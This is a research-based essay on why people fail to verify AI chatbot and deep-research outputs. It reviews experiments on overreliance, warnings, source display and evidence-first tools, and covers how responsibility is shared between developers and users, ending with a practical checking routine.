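People might also check less when they trust the organisation behind an adviser, such as a bank or a hospital. This is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), found few studies of such advisers in real settings, and found that researchers often infer people's scepticism from their final choice. All 18 studies in the review's table examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine verification and only two examine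 scepticism.

There is better evidence linking skipped checks to general trust in chatbots. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside source. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

### Which remedies work

A good remedy reduces overreliance (accepting wrong output that a check would have exposed) without making people reject correct advice. Many experiments can't measure both effects. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, for instance, paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer correctly more often, but the AI was almost always wrong, so any reduction in its influence counted as an improvement.

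General warnings are the easiest remedy to add but the least effective. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In another experiment, measures that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

More suspicion can even do harm. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Overall, this suspicion was associated with slightly lower accuracy, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. With a more reliable chatbot, it would probably have reduced their accuracy more.

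Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors and decide when to rely on it. The experiment covered three kinds of task. A reader of deep-research reports could use a similar description, such as "this tool often drops the conditions attached to a figure".

Showing sources also helps more than showing explanations. In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review, sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation makes it feel complete. But sources can't help much if people don't open them, and Yazan and colleagues' participants rarely opened the chatbot's links.

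Marking the uncertain parts of an answer can also change behaviour, according to the review, and explanations that match a model's internal confidence bring users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. Readers can't easily apply either remedy themselves, because most products don't show the model's internal confidence, and the confidence level a tool gives when asked may be badly calibrated.

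Hiding the AI's answer until the user asks for it does little. In Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment, unpaid participants had to request each piece of advice, and did so for an average of 5.3 of six questions. They said "I don't know" about as rarely as people who saw the advice automatically. A pause seems more likely to help if the user has to do something useful during it, such as making a judgement or looking at the evidence.

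In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built such a pause into a tool for food scientists. They first watched five graduate students use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. The researchers had planted errors, some of which reversed whether a chemical was associated with more disease or less. The students tended to judge the evidence in light of the chatbot's answer (anchoring) and trusted the tables too much, so the new tool shows a summary of the evidence before it reveals the answer.

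Six people with food-science experience then tried it. They inspected the evidence before seeing the answer and traced some discrepancies back to their causes. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group, so the trial doesn't show how many more errors people caught with it. Participants could not notice a fact that was missing both from the evidence and from their own knowledge.

Making a full judgement before seeing the AI's view has a similar limit, because it doesn't expose mistakes that the person and the AI share, as happened with the specialists in *DeepFact*.

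The evidence for training is thin. Caulfield's assessment of his own lessons and the Lehigh University course don't show how many errors a trained reader would catch in a long AI report, or whether the improvement would last. It is also unclear whether the effects of payment and changes of tone would last, because Marcoccia's and Yazan's teams measured behaviour during a single session.

### Which skills protect people

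Subject knowledge helps people notice what a report leaves out. Some of the food scientists used theirs to recognise gaps in the evidence that someone new to the field could not have recognised. But knowledge doesn't reliably help people spot false statements. Even the *DeepFact* specialists accepted many planted errors in their own fields. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which experts trusted wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

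In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. They may have mistaken recognising the subject for knowing the specific fact. The homeowner who has read a lot about heat pumps may therefore be most at risk from a false claim that sounds familiar.

Relying on AI may also weaken the knowledge people need to check it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned. It contrasts generative AI with calculators and search engines, which leave the reasoning to the student. Shaw and Nave cite reports that doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies (internal examinations with a camera) became worse at diagnosing without it.

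Searching for sources doesn't replace the separate skill of evaluating them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers think that many participants stopped as soon as one page agreed with the chatbot. They also cite five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable pages. These results support learning to judge sources through lateral reading, and suggest that a search alone shouldn't count as a check.

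In the same experiment, people who generally consulted a second AI tool did better, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they did so more than usual. They may have differed from other participants in some other way, so the result is weak evidence that asking a second chatbot helps.

Basic statistics has the least direct evidence, because none of these experiments measured it. The case for it rests on errors that people could have caught with simple arithmetic or one good question, such as the wrong totals in Deloitte's university report and BloomTech's 100% placement rate from a sample of one. Sometimes readers need to ask what a figure is being compared with. Anthropic found that people were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on its replies. That could mean 5.6% compared with 1%, or 56% compared with 10%, so a reader needs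 the share in the other conversations to know whether the difference is large.

People often cite the same finding when they recommend asking follow-up questions. It shows that follow-up and critical questions occur together, perhaps because careful people ask both. What people ask and where they look next matter more than how long they talk. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots were more eager to question the chatbot but less likely to consult anything else, so they were checking the chatbot's claims by asking the chatbot.

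*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a more extreme case among software engineering students, some of whom stopped evaluating what the AI produced and then turned to it even more when they got stuck. They felt ashamed of depending on it and frustrated when it was confidently wrong, and the researchers believe these feelings gave them less reason to break the habit. A follow-up question to the AI is more useful if readers can check the answer outside the conversation, such as a request for a passage that they can look up in the source.

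Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study could recognize fairly often that they had no basis for an answer when they worked without AI, but almost never when they used it. Paying them for accuracy restored only a little of this ability, so telling people that a decision is important probably won't restore it either. If readers write "I don't know" before opening a report, they at least have a record that their later belief came from the tool.

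General AI literacy seems to help people judge answers but not to make them check more. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate their familiarity with seven AI terms. Those who rated themselves higher were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but no more likely to open another source. The researchers suggest that AI-literate users make better sense of what they read. Because participants rated themselves after the task, the ratings may partly reflect confidence.

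### Who should do the checking

In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 91.5% said authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations, and 2.1% said the developers of AI tools were. Courts likewise hold lawyers responsible for their citations, which makes sense where a professional signs work that someone else relies on. But 70.2% of the same respondents strongly supported automatic reference checks when papers are submitted, so many who held authors responsible didn't expect them to do all the checking by hand.

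The best argument for giving developers more of the responsibility is that users are bad at choosing what to check. Yazan and colleagues' participants did not check wrong answers more often than right ones, and general warnings hardly change behaviour. Fixing the product helps even the people who never check. For example, Rao and colleagues' urlhealth program removed most of the dead links from three models' answers. Xu and colleagues want developers to go further and make tools report "not found" when they can't locate a source.

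Leaving checks to users also places the most work on the people whom the tools serve worst, since worse answers need more checking. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had problems with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. Some of them also have unreliable connections and expensive mobile data, so every extra page costs them money. The figures are self-reported and can't show whether bad answers caused the extra checking.

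The law has started to put some of the duty on organisations that offer AI advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but the experiments on warnings give little reason to expect that information alone will make people check.

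However, developers can't take over the whole job. A developer doesn't know that the homeowner wants to keep the old radiators unless told, and can't tell which claim would change the homeowner's decision. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, people using chatbots did badly partly because they left out important symptoms. Better products may also make users less careful. If errors become rarer, each check finds fewer of them and people have less reason to keep checking, as is already true for reviewers of scientific papers.

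It is reasonable to assign each fault to whoever can catch it most easily. Developers should test links, compare quotations with their sources and place the supporting passage beside each claim, because the same fix works for everyone. Users have to decide which claims matter to them and whether the evidence fits their circumstances. Professionals who pass the results on to a client should do both kinds of checking, since the client usually can't.

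### A short routine

No experiment has tested this routine as a whole. The right-hand column shows which steps have some experimental support and which rest on judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Before opening the report, write down your own answer or "I don't know" | Judgement. People anchor on AI answers, but no result here shows that writing first prevents it with long reports |
| List the decisive claims and check them all, however sure you feel | Partly evidence. People's own choices of when to check did not pick out the wrong answers, and familiarity misled them |
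| Look for the specific faults this kind of tool makes | Evidence from three other kinds of task |
| Read the source before the report's explanation of it | Partly evidence. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and explanations increased it, but the order is a judgement |
| Write "unknown" beside any claim the check did not settle | Judgement, because available answers make people forget what they don't know |
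| Use the claims that pass | Partly evidence. General suspicion also led people to reject correct answers |

The office worker considering the one-year course might begin by writing, "I don't know what graduates of this course earn." When the report then gives a starting salary of $58,000, the worker can look back at the note and remember that the figure came from the report and hasn't yet been checked against the school's own page.
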